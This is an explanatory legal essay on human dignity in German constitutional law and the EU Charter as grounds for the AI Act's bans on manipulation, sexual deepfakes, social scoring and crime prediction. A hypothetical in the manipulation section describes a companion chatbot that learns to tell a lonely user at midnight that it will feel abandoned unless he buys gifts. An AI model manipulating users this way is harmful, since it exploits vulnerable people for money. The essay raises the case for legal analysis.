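# Human dignity as the constitutional basis of the EU AI Act's prohibitions

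## What does human dignity mean in German and EU constitutional law?

The AI Act is the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence. Its Article 5 bans a short list of practices outright, including covert manipulation and scoring people by their social behaviour. One reason given in the Act's recitals, the non-binding numbered paragraphs before the articles that explain an EU law, is that these practices contradict respect for human dignity. In European law, human dignity is the principle that every person has a worth that the state must respect and protect, and it has its own legal texts, tests and court decisions. It comes first in both the German constitution's list of rights and the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights. German judges have worked with the principle longest, and much of the vocabulary that lawyers use to discuss the AI Act's bans comes from them.

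### Article 1 of the Basic Law

Germany's constitution, the *Basic Law of the Federal Republic of Germany*, starts its catalogue of rights with the words "Human dignity shall be inviolable", and the next sentence makes it the duty of all state authority to respect and protect that dignity. The German adjective, *unantastbar*, literally means "untouchable" and is somewhat stronger than the English. The drafters wrote in 1949, four years after the fall of a regime that had decided whose lives counted and whose did not. They put the person first, whereas the Weimar constitution of 1919 had begun with the form of the state. In the second paragraph, the German people "therefore" acknowledge human rights as the basis of every community, which makes dignity the reason for the rights that follow.

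The state has separate duties to respect dignity and to protect it. The duty to respect forbids the state from violating dignity, and the duty to protect obliges it to step in when private parties do so. Without the duty to protect, it would be hard to see how dignity could support a law aimed mainly at companies.

A two-thirds majority in both chambers can amend most of the Basic Law, but Article 79(3), which Germans call the eternity clause, prohibits any amendment that affects the principles laid down in Article 1.

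Courts also apply dignity differently from other rights. Parliament may limit most rights by statute, and a court then asks whether the limit serves a legitimate aim, whether it is suitable and necessary for that aim, and whether the gain is proportionate to the loss. Lawyers call the weighing in the last step balancing. On the prevailing view in Germany, dignity cannot be balanced, so no public benefit can justify a measure that violates it. The dispute is therefore about whether a measure infringes dignity in the first place. A minority of commentators would allow some weighing when deciding what counts as a violation. Because a violation cannot be justified, judges have good reason to find one rarely, and German judges have mostly done so.

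### The object formula and the hijacked airliner

German lawyers usually define human dignity with the object formula. It derives from Immanuel Kant's principle, in the *Groundwork of the Metaphysics of Morals* (1785), that one should treat humanity in every person always also as an end and never merely as a means. The principle allows people to use one another as means, as a patient uses a surgeon, provided they also treat each other as ends. In 1956 the constitutional scholar Günter Dürig turned this idea into a legal test under which, in his wording, dignity is violated when a concrete human being is degraded to an object, to a mere means, to a replaceable quantity. Because the test defines dignity by what violates it, a court can recognise a breach without first choosing between religious and philosophical accounts of human worth. Germany's Federal Constitutional Court adopted the formula,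 but has also expressed doubts about how much can be decided with it.

Its best-known application is the Federal Constitutional Court's *Judgment of 15 February 2006*, on the Aviation Security Act. Parliament passed the Act after the attacks of 11 September 2001 and a January 2003 incident in which an armed man circled a hijacked light aircraft over Frankfurt's banking district and threatened to crash it into the European Central Bank. Section 14(3) allowed the Minister of Defence, or the minister's deputy, to order the armed forces to shoot down an aircraft if someone meant to use it to kill people and nothing else would avert the danger. Six complainants, all frequent flyers, argued that the section let the state deliberately kill the victims of a crime.

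The Court started from the right to life. The Basic Law allows parliament to limit this right, but a law that does so must also respect dignity, because life is the physical basis of dignity. The Court then considered the position of the passengers and crew at the moment of the order to shoot. They are shut in a confined space and cannot influence events or escape the hijackers or the fighter jets. The hijackers already treat them as objects. If the state shoots, it does the same, because it kills them as a means of saving others and decides on its own whether they will live. The Court found that this was enough to violate their dignity, and it did not compare the number of people on board with the number on the ground.

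The Court also raised a practical concern. The pilots' association Vereinigung Cockpit had told it that an interceptor can approach a suspicious aircraft only to a limited extent, that the hijackers' aims would usually remain a guess until the end, and that a minister might therefore give the order too early. The Court considered it inconceivable that a statute could authorize killing innocent people, "especially" when such uncertainties exist. The word "especially" suggests that the uncertainty reinforced the conclusion but was not necessary for it.

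Five counter-arguments failed:

- Passengers do not consent to being shot down by boarding a plane. The Court called this idea a preposterous fiction.
- It makes no difference that they may be doomed anyway, because dignity does not shrink with the time a person has left.
- They are not part of the weapon. To say so is to describe people as components of a thing, which is the very treatment that the object formula condemns.
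- A citizen's duty to die for the survival of the state, if there is one, was irrelevant here, since the Act dealt with accidents and crimes and not with attempts to destroy the legal order.
- The state does owe protection to the people on the ground, but it may protect them only by means that the constitution allows.

The hijackers themselves got a different answer. They have dignity too, yet the Federal Constitutional Court found that shooting down a plane with only attackers on board would respect it: the state would be holding them responsible for a course of events that they had chosen and could break off at any time. With dignity out of the way, ordinary proportionality came back in, and the power passed that test. Both groups would have died in the same way. What separated them was whether the state's treatment answered to something they had done and could stop doing. (The section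 fell in its entirety all the same, because the federal parliament had no power to authorise military weapons for this purpose.)

### From the microcensus to police software

In the cases about data, each piece of information is often trivial on its own. In the first, a woman in Bavaria refused to answer the 60 questions of the microcensus, a compulsory survey of one per cent of the population, and the district office fined her 100 marks. The local court doubted whether the state could make people report where they had gone on holiday, how they had travelled and whether they had stayed in a rented room or on a campsite, so it referred the matter to the Constitutional Court in Karlsruhe.

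German lawyers still quote a passage from the Federal Constitutional Court's *Order of the First Senate of 16 July 1969*. The judges wrote that it would be incompatible with human dignity for the state to claim the power to forcibly register and catalogue a person's entire personality, even for anonymous statistics, because this would treat the person as a thing open to inspection from every side. But the woman who had objected to questions about her holidays lost, because the questions concerned her conduct in the outside world, covered nothing secret by nature, and were meant to produce anonymous data. The Court found no such cataloguing in her case, so the passage marks an outer limit but gives little help in judging how much of a personality the state may record before reaching it.

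In 1983 a new census law required the whole population to give details of religion, sources of income, education, work, journeys to work and housing, and it let the statistical offices pass some of the answers on to other authorities. The Federal Constitutional Court noted in its *Judgment of the First Senate of 15 December 1983* that authorities could now use computers to store personal data indefinitely, retrieve them within seconds from any distance, and join them into a nearly complete personality profile. The person concerned could hardly control the profile's accuracy or use. The court concluded from this that no personal data were insignificant any longer, since a harmless item can gain meaning when combined with others.

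They reasoned that people who cannot tell who knows what about them, and who worry that someone is recording any unusual behaviour, will try not to stand out. A person who expects the authorities to record attendance at a demonstration may stay at home. This limits that person's freedom and also harms democracy, which depends on citizens taking part.

The Court derived the right to informational self-determination from Article 1(1), which protects human dignity, read together with Article 2(1), which protects the free development of one's personality. The right lets people decide, in principle, on the disclosure and use of their own personal data.

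The words "in principle" mean that the new right, unlike dignity, can be limited. Article 2(1) protects free development only within the limits of other people's rights and the constitutional order, and the new right is subject to the same limits. Article 1(1) gives the right more weight and guides its interpretation but does not make it absolute. The Federal Constitutional Court also reasoned that personal data are a picture of social reality, so they do not belong exclusively to the person they describe, who lives in a community and depends on communicating with others. The state may therefore restrict the right for an overriding public interest, provided the restriction is proportionate and a clear statute fixes its purpose. The state must also build in safeguards such as duties to delete data and independent data protection officers.

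The court reached different results under the two standards. It found that the census did not violate dignity, because the questions did not amount to cataloguing anyone's personality. Under informational self-determination, it upheld the questions on condition of further safeguards, but declared void the rules that let officials check census returns against the residents' registers and pass records on individuals to ministries and municipalities. It would probably have upheld those rules if it had applied dignity alone.

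Forty years later the Federal Constitutional Court considered the same right in a case about police software. In 2017 the state of Hesse bought Gotham, an analysis system from the American company Palantir, and ran it as hessenDATA. It combined three police databases, telephone traffic data and the contents of seized mobile phones. The court's *Automated data analysis* (2023) records that 2,099 people had access and that the police used the system in about 14,000 cases a year. Some 12,000 of those were precautionary, meaning that officers wanted to prevent future offences and did not have to show that a danger was already taking shape. Hamburg had a nearly identical law, which its police had never applied.

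The judges held that automated analysis interferes with informational self-determination separately from the original collection of the data. The older safeguard, which ties data to the purpose of their collection, came from a time when human officers read and linked the data, so their working hours limited what the police could find out. Software removes that limit and can generate profiles of a person's movements, behaviour and relationships that no manual search could produce.

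How serious the interference is depends on the data and the method. *Legislation in Hesse and Hamburg regarding automated data analysis* (2023), the Federal Constitutional Court's press release on the case, lists factors such as the breadth and depth of the insight gained, the margin of error, the likelihood of discrimination and the difficulty of retracing the links the software made. A serious interference is permissible only to protect particularly weighty interests, such as life, limb or liberty, and only where there is at least an identifiable danger to them. A statute that confines the tool to narrow data and simple matching can set a lower threshold.

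Neither state's law contained such limits. Their wording covered self-learning systems and even predictions of how dangerous a particular person might be. The police did not yet have this technology, but that was no defence, because the Federal Constitutional Court judges a power by what it legally permits. The Court declared Hamburg's provision void and let Hesse's remain in force under strict conditions until 30 September 2023 at the latest.

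The judges thus considered predictive policing with AI, and they set thresholds and conditions for automated analysis after saying that it is justifiable in principle. The judgment should be read with some caution, because the complaint was admissible only on the threshold for using the power. The Federal Constitutional Court expressly did not decide whether the procedural safeguards were adequate for self-learning systems. Even so, the judgment makes it harder to trace a flat ban on an AI practice directly to the German data cases. In all three cases the state wanted information about people, and the Court never found that dignity itself forbade the measure.

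### Article 1 of the Charter and the Omega case

The Charter, binding since 2009, begins with nearly the same words as the Basic Law: "Human dignity is inviolable. It must be respected and protected." It applies to the EU's own institutions, and to the member states only when they implement EU law, under Article 51(1), which *Exploring the Limits of the EU Charter of Fundamental Rights* quotes. The Charter therefore binds the legislature that made the AI Act.

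The drafters of the EU Charter also prepared official Explanations of its text. These are not law, but the Charter's preamble requires courts to interpret it with due regard to them. FRA's *Article 1*, a page from the EU Agency for Fundamental Rights, reproduces the relevant passage. According to the Explanations, dignity is both a right in itself and the real basis of the other rights. Nobody may use a Charter right to harm another person's dignity. Because dignity is part of the substance of every Charter right, the state must respect it even when restricting one of those rights.

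This last idea connects with Article 52(1), which requires any limit on a Charter right to have a basis in law, respect the essence of the right, and be proportionate to an objective of general interest or to the protection of other people's rights. The essence requirement applies before any balancing. In the *Schrems* judgment of 2015, for example, the EU's Court of Justice held that a law giving authorities general access to the content of electronic communications compromises the essence of the right to private life, and a good purpose cannot justify such a law. Combined with the Explanations, this rule protects dignity indirectly as well, because a restriction of privacy or equality that also degrades the person violates the essence of that right, whether or not anyone pleads Article 1. Most commentators treat Article 1 itself as absolute, relying on the word "inviolable" and on the Explanations,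 although the wording of Article 52(1) covers dignity too. Their reading has far less case law behind it than the equivalent reading in Germany.

The decision that lawyers cite most was made before the Charter became binding. In 1994 a company called Omega opened a "laserdrome" in Bonn, where players fired laser devices shaped like sub-machine guns at sensors, some of them on other players' jackets. The city's police authority banned games of "playing at killing" people and set a fine of 10,000 marks for each game. The game format came from a British company and was lawful in Britain, and Omega argued that the ban infringed the freedom to provide services across borders.

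The German Federal Administrative Court had no doubt that the game offended against dignity. Trüe's *Introduction to EU Law* reprints the full judgment, which summarises the German court's reasoning. The German judges accepted that the game did not degrade the opponent. They objected that it could awaken or strengthen in the player an attitude that denies other people's claim to respect, and in their view nobody can waive dignity for the sake of entertainment. Unlike in the airliner case, nobody here is turned into an object, and everyone has paid to take part. Dignity in German law evidently extends beyond Dürig's formula to cover a public value that can override the wishes of the people involved.

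The Court of Justice upheld the ban. According to its press release, *Community law does not preclude the prohibition imposed in Germany* (2004), EU law seeks to ensure respect for human dignity as a general principle, and protecting dignity is a legitimate interest that can justify restricting a market freedom. A state that relies on public policy must show a genuine and sufficiently serious threat to a fundamental interest of society, but other member states need not share its conception of how to protect dignity. The ban was also proportionate because it covered only the variant with human targets.

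The judgment, which Trüe reprints in full, is far from a transfer of German doctrine. The Court of Justice called it immaterial that dignity has a special status in Germany as an independent fundamental right. The German court had suggested that dignity's importance made further enquiry into proportionality unnecessary, but the Court of Justice examined proportionality anyway. It was testing a restriction on trade, not an injury to dignity, so it did not let other interests override dignity. Still, it treated dignity as one weighty public interest that a state may invoke, did not define it, and did not use the object formula.

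The EU concept of dignity draws on more than German law. Article 1 of the Charter is worded much like the Basic Law, but the Court of Justice takes its general principles from the constitutional traditions common to the member states, which differ on dignity more than the shared word suggests. Among the national clauses that FRA collects, Italy's constitution grants all citizens "equal social dignity" and forbids private business to harm human dignity. Belgium's ties a life in keeping with human dignity to work, social security, health care and housing. Finland's prohibits treatment that violates dignity, alongside torture and the death penalty, while Ireland's mentions dignity in its preamble. The Court of Justice did not have to resolve these differences in *Omega*, because the only question was whether one country could protect dignity more strictly than its neighbours. A regulation that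 bans the same practices in all 27 member states cannot leave that choice to individual countries.

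## How did dignity enter the AI Act and its bans on manipulation and sexual deepfakes?

Dignity was part of the EU's work on AI before anyone had proposed a ban. In April 2019 the High-Level Expert Group on AI, 52 people appointed by the European Commission to advise it, published its *Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI*. The group put dignity first among the rights underlying its principles. It explained dignity much as Dürig had in 1956, saying that people deserve respect as moral subjects, rather than "merely as objects to be sifted, sorted, scored, herded, conditioned or manipulated". The guidelines were voluntary and prohibited nothing, but they listed citizen scoring and covert AI systems among their critical concerns.

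In April 2021 the Commission proposed the AI Act with bans on four practices: subliminal techniques that cause physical or psychological harm, the exploitation of age or disability with the same result, social scoring by public authorities and, with exceptions, live biometric identification by the police in public places. One recital justified all four bans on the ground that such practices conflict with several fundamental rights and with the Union's values, the first of which is respect for human dignity.

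The EU's data protection bodies relied on dignity far more heavily. In June 2021 the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the national authorities, and the European Data Protection Supervisor, which oversees the EU's own institutions, issued an advisory joint opinion on the proposal. They argued that intrusive AI which may affect dignity should be banned rather than placed in the milder "high-risk" class. They wanted to prohibit all social scoring, any automated recognition of human features in public places, biometric sorting by traits such as ethnicity, and nearly all emotion recognition. They also wanted to ban police tools that predict individual offending, arguing that these objectify the person and affect the essence of the right to dignity. They warned that the manipulation bans could become meaningless in practice if they required physical or psychological harm.

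Parliament took up much of this list in its position of June 2023. It added bans on biometric categorisation by sensitive traits, predictive policing, the untargeted scraping of facial images, and emotion recognition in policing, border control, workplaces and schools. It also removed the exceptions for live biometric identification and rewrote the manipulation ban into nearly its present form. Parliament stated in its recitals that biometric categorisation and predictive policing violate human dignity. The negotiators who reached a deal in December 2023 kept most of the new bans in narrower form and restored exceptions for the police. The Act of June 2024 has eight bans. Its recitals on categorisation and crime prediction no longer mention dignity, but the recital on social scoring still does, as does the general justification from 2021, which became recital 28 with minor wording changes.

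Recital 28 therefore covers twice as many bans as the sentence it comes from. That makes it weak evidence that lawmakers tested each ban against a worked-out idea of dignity.

### What recital 28 can and cannot do

The recital describes manipulative, exploitative and social control practices as particularly harmful and abusive, and says they should be prohibited because they conflict with EU values and fundamental rights. Its list of values includes dignity and closely follows Article 2 of the Treaty on European Union, which names respect for human dignity as a founding value of the Union. The recital then names specific rights, including non-discrimination, data protection, privacy and the rights of the child, but does not cite Article 1 of the Charter.

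The same is true of the general part of the European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence practices* (2025). Paragraph 8 repeats the recital and adds ten Charter articles by number, but not Article 1. The Commission approved this text in February 2025. It enacted the Guidelines that July, according to BioDiritto's *Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence practices* (2025), a University of Trento summary. The Commission's Guidelines are not binding, and only the Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively.

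The EU's power to pass the Act comes from two articles of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union (TFEU), not from dignity. The EU may legislate only where the member states have given it a competence in the treaties, and Article 51(2) of the Charter confirms that the Charter creates no new ones. Article 114 TFEU allows laws that align national rules so that the internal market works, and Article 16 TFEU allows rules on personal data. The European Commission explains that Article 16 supports the rules on three police uses: remote biometric identification, biometric categorisation and individual risk assessment. All the other bans, including the ban on manipulation, rest on Article 114.

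The EU bans manipulation under its power to regulate the internal market, on the reasoning that diverging national rules on AI would obstruct trade and a single set is needed. The Court of Justice allows such a law to serve other aims too. In its tobacco cases, it held that public health may be a decisive factor in lawmakers' choices, provided the law actually improves the internal market. Dignity, which justified one country's exception to free trade in *Omega*, can have the same role in the AI Act, where it helps to justify a rule for the whole market.

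Dignity can also guide interpretation, within limits. The European Commission accepts in paragraph 51 of the Guidelines that the Act must be read in the light of the Charter. In paragraph 57, however, it calls for a narrow reading of the bans, partly because they carry the Act's highest fines, up to 35 million euros or 7 per cent of a company's worldwide annual turnover. A court could use dignity to choose between two plausible readings of a condition, but it could hardly use it to ignore a condition in the text.

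### The bans on manipulation and exploitation

Article 5(1)(a) bans AI manipulation only if a practice meets four conditions:

1. Someone places an AI system on the market, puts it into service or uses it.
2. The system deploys subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques.
3. The objective or effect is to distort behaviour materially. The techniques must appreciably impair people's ability to make an informed decision, and so lead them to a decision they would not otherwise have taken.
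4. This causes significant harm to them or to others, or is reasonably likely to.

Article 5(1)(b) prohibits exploiting vulnerabilities due to age, disability or a specific social or economic situation. It keeps the elements of material distortion of behaviour and significant harm from Article 5(1)(a), but it requires no particular technique and does not mention informed decisions.

Neither provision contains the word "dignity", nor does recital 29, which explains them. The recital instead justifies them as protecting autonomy, because AI can push people into unwanted behaviour, or deceive them, in ways that subvert and impair their decision-making and free choices.

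The Commission added dignity in paragraph 59 of the Guidelines. It starts from autonomy, citing recital 29, and then says the two bans also aim to protect the right to human dignity in Article 1 of the Charter, which "includes individual autonomy as an essential aspect". According to the Commission, the bans are meant to prevent AI systems from reducing individuals to "mere tools for achieving certain ends". This wording is very close to the object formula, with "tools" in place of "means". The Bundesnetzagentur's *Prohibited practices*, a guidance page from Germany's network regulator, repeats the explanation almost word for word and cites no German case on dignity.

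The link is plausible, because steering someone by hidden means treats them as a tool. But it comes from a non-binding document that the Commission approved eight months after lawmakers signed the Act. The Commission also cites no judgment to support its claim that dignity includes autonomy. That claim would be controversial in *Omega*, where the German court used dignity to override willing adults' choices.

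### A companion chatbot, condition by condition

Suppose a company sells a companion chatbot and trains it to maximise revenue. One user is a lonely man of 45. The system learns from his behaviour that he spends more money late at night and after messages that express hurt, so it starts telling him around midnight that it will feel abandoned unless he buys it a virtual gift.

The company meets the first condition because it developed the chatbot and sells it under its own name, which makes it a provider. The man has no obligations under the Act, which exempts people who use AI for purely personal, non-professional purposes.

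The midnight messages probably count as purposefully manipulative, the European Commission's term for techniques designed to influence behaviour in a way that undermines free choice, typically by exploiting cognitive biases or psychological vulnerabilities. It does not matter that no employee wrote them, because the ban also covers manipulation that a system learns in training. Reminding the man that he is talking to software would not necessarily help the company, because Recital 29 extends to people who notice an attempt to influence them and still cannot resist it. The company would be in a better position if the behaviour was incidental and it had taken appropriate steps to prevent harm.

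Material distortion is harder to establish, because ordinary persuasion is lawful and many people regret late-night purchases even when nobody has manipulated them. An authority would normally ask how the messages affect an average member of the targeted group. Where the manipulation is personalised, as here, the Commission would let it examine the particular user instead. The authority need only show that the technique is likely to distort the man's decisions, not that it did. The company's own data might settle the matter if they showed that he buys almost nothing without the expressions of hurt.

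The outcome then depends on harm. If he spends his entire savings of 9,000 euros in a year and falls behind with the rent, that is very likely significant financial harm. Psychological harm can also count, and it may build up slowly. One of the Commission's examples is a companion app that makes users emotionally dependent and may lead to suicidal behaviour. If he instead spends 15 euros a month, can easily afford it and would be embarrassed to learn how the chatbot works, that is probably not significant harm, so Article 5(1)(a) does not apply.

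In both versions, the company uses the man's loneliness to extract money from him, which offends against his dignity if paragraph 59 is right about "mere tools". The AI Act bans only the version that ruins him. Press coverage of the Guidelines sometimes missed this distinction. BusinessWorld's *EU lays out guidelines on misuse of AI* reported that websites may not use AI to trick users into spending money. Newswav's *Europe bans emotion-tracking artificial intelligence under landmark AI rules* was more accurate and mentioned "substantial financial commitments".

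Article 5(1)(b) would not help the man much because loneliness is not on its list. He would have to show that his vulnerability came from his age, a disability or a specific social or economic situation such as extreme poverty. An 85-year-old user could rely on age, and an authority would then not need to identify a manipulative technique, though it would still need to show significant harm.

The AI Act's ban on manipulation, which the European Commission links to Article 1 of the Charter, does not cover cases below the threshold of significant harm, but these may be illegal under other laws. The Unfair Commercial Practices Directive, the EU's main law against misleading and aggressive selling, prohibits practices that are likely to distort consumers' buying decisions and does not require significant harm. Data protection law may apply to the profiling. The AI Act's ban also allows developers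 to experiment with manipulative techniques before they put a product on the market, although the Commission expects them to follow recognised ethical standards.

The harm condition has changed since the data protection bodies criticised it in 2021. The proposal counted only physical and psychological harm. The Act drops this restriction, so financial loss can count, but it requires the harm to be significant. This is an improvement for the man with the chatbot, because under the proposal his lost savings would not have counted unless he had also suffered physical or psychological harm.

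### The ban on sexual deepfakes

The two newest bans have no such threshold. They come from *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, which mostly postpones or simplifies duties under the AI Act. The Commission's November 2025 proposal contained no new bans, but Parliament and the Council, which represents the member states' governments, added these two in negotiations that ended on 7 May 2026. By then, "nudification" apps, which turn an ordinary photograph into a realistic nude, had become widespread. The bans have applied since 2 December 2026.

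Article 5(1)(ba) covers AI systems that generate or manipulate realistic images, video, audio or similar material of an identifiable person's intimate parts, or of that person in sexually explicit activities, without the person's explicit consent to this use. Article 5(1)(bb) covers child sexual abuse material and has no consent exception, but it allows defences under national law, for example when the police create material for an investigation.

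Many general image generators could produce such pictures if someone tried hard enough, so paragraph 1a sets separate tests for providers and deployers. A provider breaks the law if the system's intended purpose is to produce the banned material. It also breaks the law if the system's design makes such material a reasonably foreseeable and reproducible outcome, without significant technical modification, and the system lacks reasonable and adequate safeguards. Recital 12's examples of safeguards include cleaning the training data, training the model to refuse and filtering its output. A deployer, meaning a person or organisation that uses the system under its own authority, breaks the law only by using it for the purpose of making the material. A designer who uses a poorly protected image generator for furniture catalogues does not break the law, even if a nude appears by accident.

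Paragraph 1b excludes edits, such as brightening an existing nude photograph, that neither increase the exposure of intimate parts nor change the nature of the sexual activity shown. Recital 12 also excludes cartoonish or physically impossible bodies.

The amendment's recitals give dignity a more definite place than those of the original Act. Recital 11 describes non-consensual intimate material as sexual violence and abuse, and lists "victims' human dignity" first among the fundamental rights at risk, followed by autonomy, integrity and private life. Recital 14 cites Article 1 of the Charter, along with seven other provisions, to justify restricting freedom of expression and the freedom to conduct a business, and describes the restrictions as closely tailored and proportionate. As in *Omega*, dignity is an interest that justifies limiting someone else's freedom. The regulation's legal basis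 is still Article 114 TFEU, and recital 11 accordingly adds that the amendment will clarify companies' obligations.

Dignity seems to explain the bans on sexual deepfakes better than it explains the manipulation ban. Nobody has to show that the woman in a fake nude lost her job or fell ill. It is enough that someone used her likeness as sexual material without her consent, even if she never finds out. The same picture is lawful if she consents, which fits a view of dignity that includes autonomy.

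Consent cannot explain the ban on child sexual abuse material, because the ban also covers wholly synthetic images that show no real child. Recital 11 instead refers to a grave risk to human dignity in general and to the danger of normalising sexual violence against children. This is closer to the German court's objection to the laserdrome, which concerned the attitude the game might encourage in players. The two bans therefore seem to require different versions of dignity, though the recital is too short to show that lawmakers intended this.

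The ban applies less readily to private users than to companies. A man who uses AI to undress a colleague in a photograph at home and shows no one may fall under the exemption for personal, non-professional use. The European Commission wrote in 2025 that criminal activity is not purely personal, but the EU's directive on violence against women requires states to punish such deepfakes only when someone makes them accessible to the public and serious harm is likely. Where national law is no stricter, the colleague is protected in practice by the ban on companies offering him the tool. App stores matter for the same reason, and Stanciuc (2026), in *EU ban on AI nudification apps takes effect*, reported that the Commission had begun to ask Google, Apple and Meta about their platforms' role in spreading the apps.

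### Objections to how lawmakers made the ban

Opposition to the new ban came partly from organisations that had campaigned for a stronger AI Act. *The AI Omnibus* (2026), a joint position of the digital rights network EDRi, Amnesty International, Access Now and others, accepts that the harms are real and severe but objects first to the procedure. Article 112 of the Act already requires the Commission to review the list of bans every year, and the paper argues that this route would have allowed proper consultation, particularly with the communities affected. Lawmakers instead added the ban to a fast-moving proposal that the Commission had presented as technical simplification. EDRi suspected that a popular ban was making a deregulatory package look protective of rights.

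The organisations also thought the wording might be too broad. They feared that companies would filter too much, harming sex workers and restricting consensual adult expression and sexual health information, and that providers might become liable whenever someone misused a general-purpose system. In their view, the emphasis on identifiable people and body parts missed the real issue for adult victims, which is consent.

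Neither Parliament nor the Council seems to have answered EDRi directly, but the recitals address several of its points. Recital 10 refers to the review under Article 112 and cites the rapid spread of the technology as the reason to act. Recital 12 exempts accidental output and limits the expected safeguards to those that are reasonable for the particular system and the way its provider releases it.

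The recitals answer much of the substantive criticism. Article 5(1)(ba) does depend on consent, and identifiability connects an image to a person who could give it. A provider is not liable merely because someone circumvents its safeguards, although it may have to take corrective measures. The worry about excessive filtering is harder to dismiss, because a company facing a fine of up to 7 per cent of its turnover has good reason to block lawful images as well.

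The procedural complaint is stronger politically than legally. Article 112 obliges the Commission to review the list but does not stop Parliament and the Council from amending it by ordinary legislation. Still, recital 10 does not explain why the affected groups had so little opportunity to comment. Techkoll's *EU förbjuder AI-appar som skapar sexuella bilder utan samtycke från i dag* (2026) reports that the Commission is consulting on draft guidelines for the ban until 8 January 2027, so these groups can now comment, though on a narrower question.

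## Does dignity explain the bans on social scoring, crime prediction and facial surveillance?

The six original bans left to consider are those in Article 5(1)(c) to (h). Lawmakers named dignity in the recital for only one of them, the ban on social scoring. In its Guidelines, the Commission mentions dignity for two more, emotion recognition and the biometric sorting of people by sensitive traits, but not for crime prediction, face scraping or live facial recognition. These omissions prove little, because recital 28 invokes dignity for all the bans. Comparing what each ban forbids with what dignity would forbid is more useful.

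### Social scoring

Article 5(1)(c) covers AI systems that evaluate or classify people over a period of time based on their social behaviour or their known, inferred or predicted personal characteristics. It bans such scoring only if the score leads to worse treatment in a social context unrelated to the one the data came from, or to treatment that is unjustified or disproportionate to what the person did. The law firm page Mishcon de Reya's *Article 5 Prohibited AI Practices* reprints the provision with its recitals.

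The European Commission explains what a score is by citing the Court of Justice's *SCHUFA* judgment of December 2023 (C-634/21), which concerned a German credit agency. SCHUFA calculated the probability that a person would repay a loan by placing the person in a group with similar characteristics and assuming that he or she would behave as the others had. The Court classed this as profiling and held that such a score can be an automated decision even when another company, such as a bank, makes the final decision. The Commission likewise accepts that the organisation that produces a social score can be different from the one that uses it against the person.

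*SCHUFA* was a data protection case, but the scoring it describes comes close to treating people as Dürig's "replaceable quantity", because anyone else with the same data would get the same score. The best dignity argument for banning social scoring adds that a general score combines parts of life that people normally keep separate, until hardly anything they do goes unassessed. In one of the Commission's examples, a municipality rates its residents' trustworthiness and withdraws benefits from those with low scores. Volunteering too little, returning library books late and putting rubbish out on the wrong day all count against them.

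Recital 31 says that social scoring systems "may violate the right to dignity and non-discrimination". *AI act*, a side-by-side text of the 2021 proposal and Parliament's amendments, shows that Parliament deleted the proposal's word "may" in June 2023, but it is back in the final Act. In paragraph 148 of the Guidelines, the Commission puts dignity first among the rights that the ban protects.

"May" is more accurate because much scoring stays lawful. Banks can score customers on income and debts, and an insurer can raise the premium of a driver whose tracking device records speeding. The Commission even leaves room for authorities to use data on behaviour in refugee camps in resettlement decisions, provided they follow migration law. Credit scoring outside the ban counts as high-risk, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act*, and the data protection rules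 on automated decisions still apply to it.

The 2021 proposal covered only scoring by public authorities. As García Majado explains in *Prohibited AI Practices under the EU AI Act*, Parliament and the Council both wanted to include private companies, which can also harm fundamental rights by scoring people. A life insurer now breaks the law if it obtains a customer's unrelated spending data from a bank and uses it to set the premium. Dignity supports this extension well because the state has a duty to protect people from private parties.

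### A welfare office's fraud score

Suppose a city pays a housing allowance to 20,000 households and can afford 400 home visits a year. It buys an AI system that gives every household a fraud score, and inspectors visit the 400 with the highest scores.

In the first version, the system uses several years of data on income, rent and past errors, but also the nationality of the claimant's spouse and posts on social media. A visit counts as unfavourable treatment because the Commission requires only that people fare worse than others, not that they suffer damage. Nationality and social media posts have no apparent connection with housing costs, so the first trigger applies and the system is illegal. Whether it also violates dignity under the object formula is less certain. The family can clear itself by showing its papers, which takes an afternoon at most. Judges who found no violation of dignity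 in 60 compulsory census questions would probably not find one here, though they might well find discrimination.

Now suppose the city removes the unrelated data but stops payment automatically whenever a score exceeds 90, and hears objections only afterwards. A family that forgot to report a small pay rise cannot pay its rent. The first trigger no longer applies, but the second very likely does, because the loss is far out of proportion to the mistake. The object formula supports the same answer fairly strongly, because the office has taken away money the family needs for its home on the basis of what similar people did, without hearing the family first.

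The Dutch childcare benefit scandal was of this kind. The Commission gives an example based on it, in which a tax authority uses criteria such as low income and dual nationality to label parents as deliberate or grossly negligent fraudsters, stops their benefits and demands the money back. AlgorithmWatch's *As of February 2025* (2025) says the Dutch system left many innocent people in despair and financial ruin.

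In a third version, the city uses only relevant data, and a high score leads only to a visit. This is lawful under Article 5. A strict reader of the object formula could still argue that the city violates a family's dignity by sending inspectors because the family resembles people who cheated. But that reading would also make every risk-based tax audit a violation, and no German court has adopted it.

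The statutory test therefore depends on where the data came from and how harsh the consequences are. The rule about contexts resembles the older data protection principle that data should be used for the purpose they were collected for, which the German census decision also relied on. Dignity better explains the rule about harsh consequences, at least in the worst cases. Even there, the Act's test is proportionality, which involves balancing.

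### Crime prediction and the presumption of innocence

Article 5(1)(d) bans AI systems that estimate how likely someone is to commit a crime, if the estimate rests "solely" on profiling or on the person's personality traits. A police system that picks out likely terrorists by age, nationality, address, type of car and marital status would break this rule. The ban does not cover software that supports a human assessment already based on objective and verifiable facts directly linked to a criminal activity. For example, if two people have discussed buying guns in a dark web chat group, the police may use AI to combine their number plate records with other data.

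The ban on crime prediction covers only predictions based "solely" on profiling or personality traits. A police force could try to escape it by adding one token fact to a profile, so the Commission requires any extra element to be "real, substantial and meaningful". It is less strict with the courts. A judge deciding on pre-trial detention may use a risk tool trained on factors that include income and employment status, as long as the judge bases the decision on an assessment of the legal grounds for detention.

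The ban also does not cover place-based prediction, such as software that forecasts burglaries by district, because it does not assess a particular person. If the software uses a district's score to rate someone who lives there, the Commission treats this as a prediction about that person, and the ban can apply.

Parliament had wanted a much broader ban, covering predictions based on a person's location or past criminal behaviour, and predictions of administrative offences as well as crimes. García Majado thinks a narrower ban was to be expected because several member states already used predictive policing tools.

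Lawmakers explain the ban on crime prediction in recital 42 by saying that people should be judged on their actual behaviour, not on behaviour that AI predicts solely from their profile or traits. The Commission summarises this reasoning in paragraph 186 of the Guidelines. The recital also relies on the presumption of innocence, which Article 48 of the Charter protects. Neither passage keeps the reference to dignity from Parliament's version.

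The argument from the presumption of innocence is that police who monitor or search people because software rates them as likely offenders are treating them as suspects without evidence of any offence. Those people cannot clear themselves, because they cannot prove they are innocent of a crime that has not happened.

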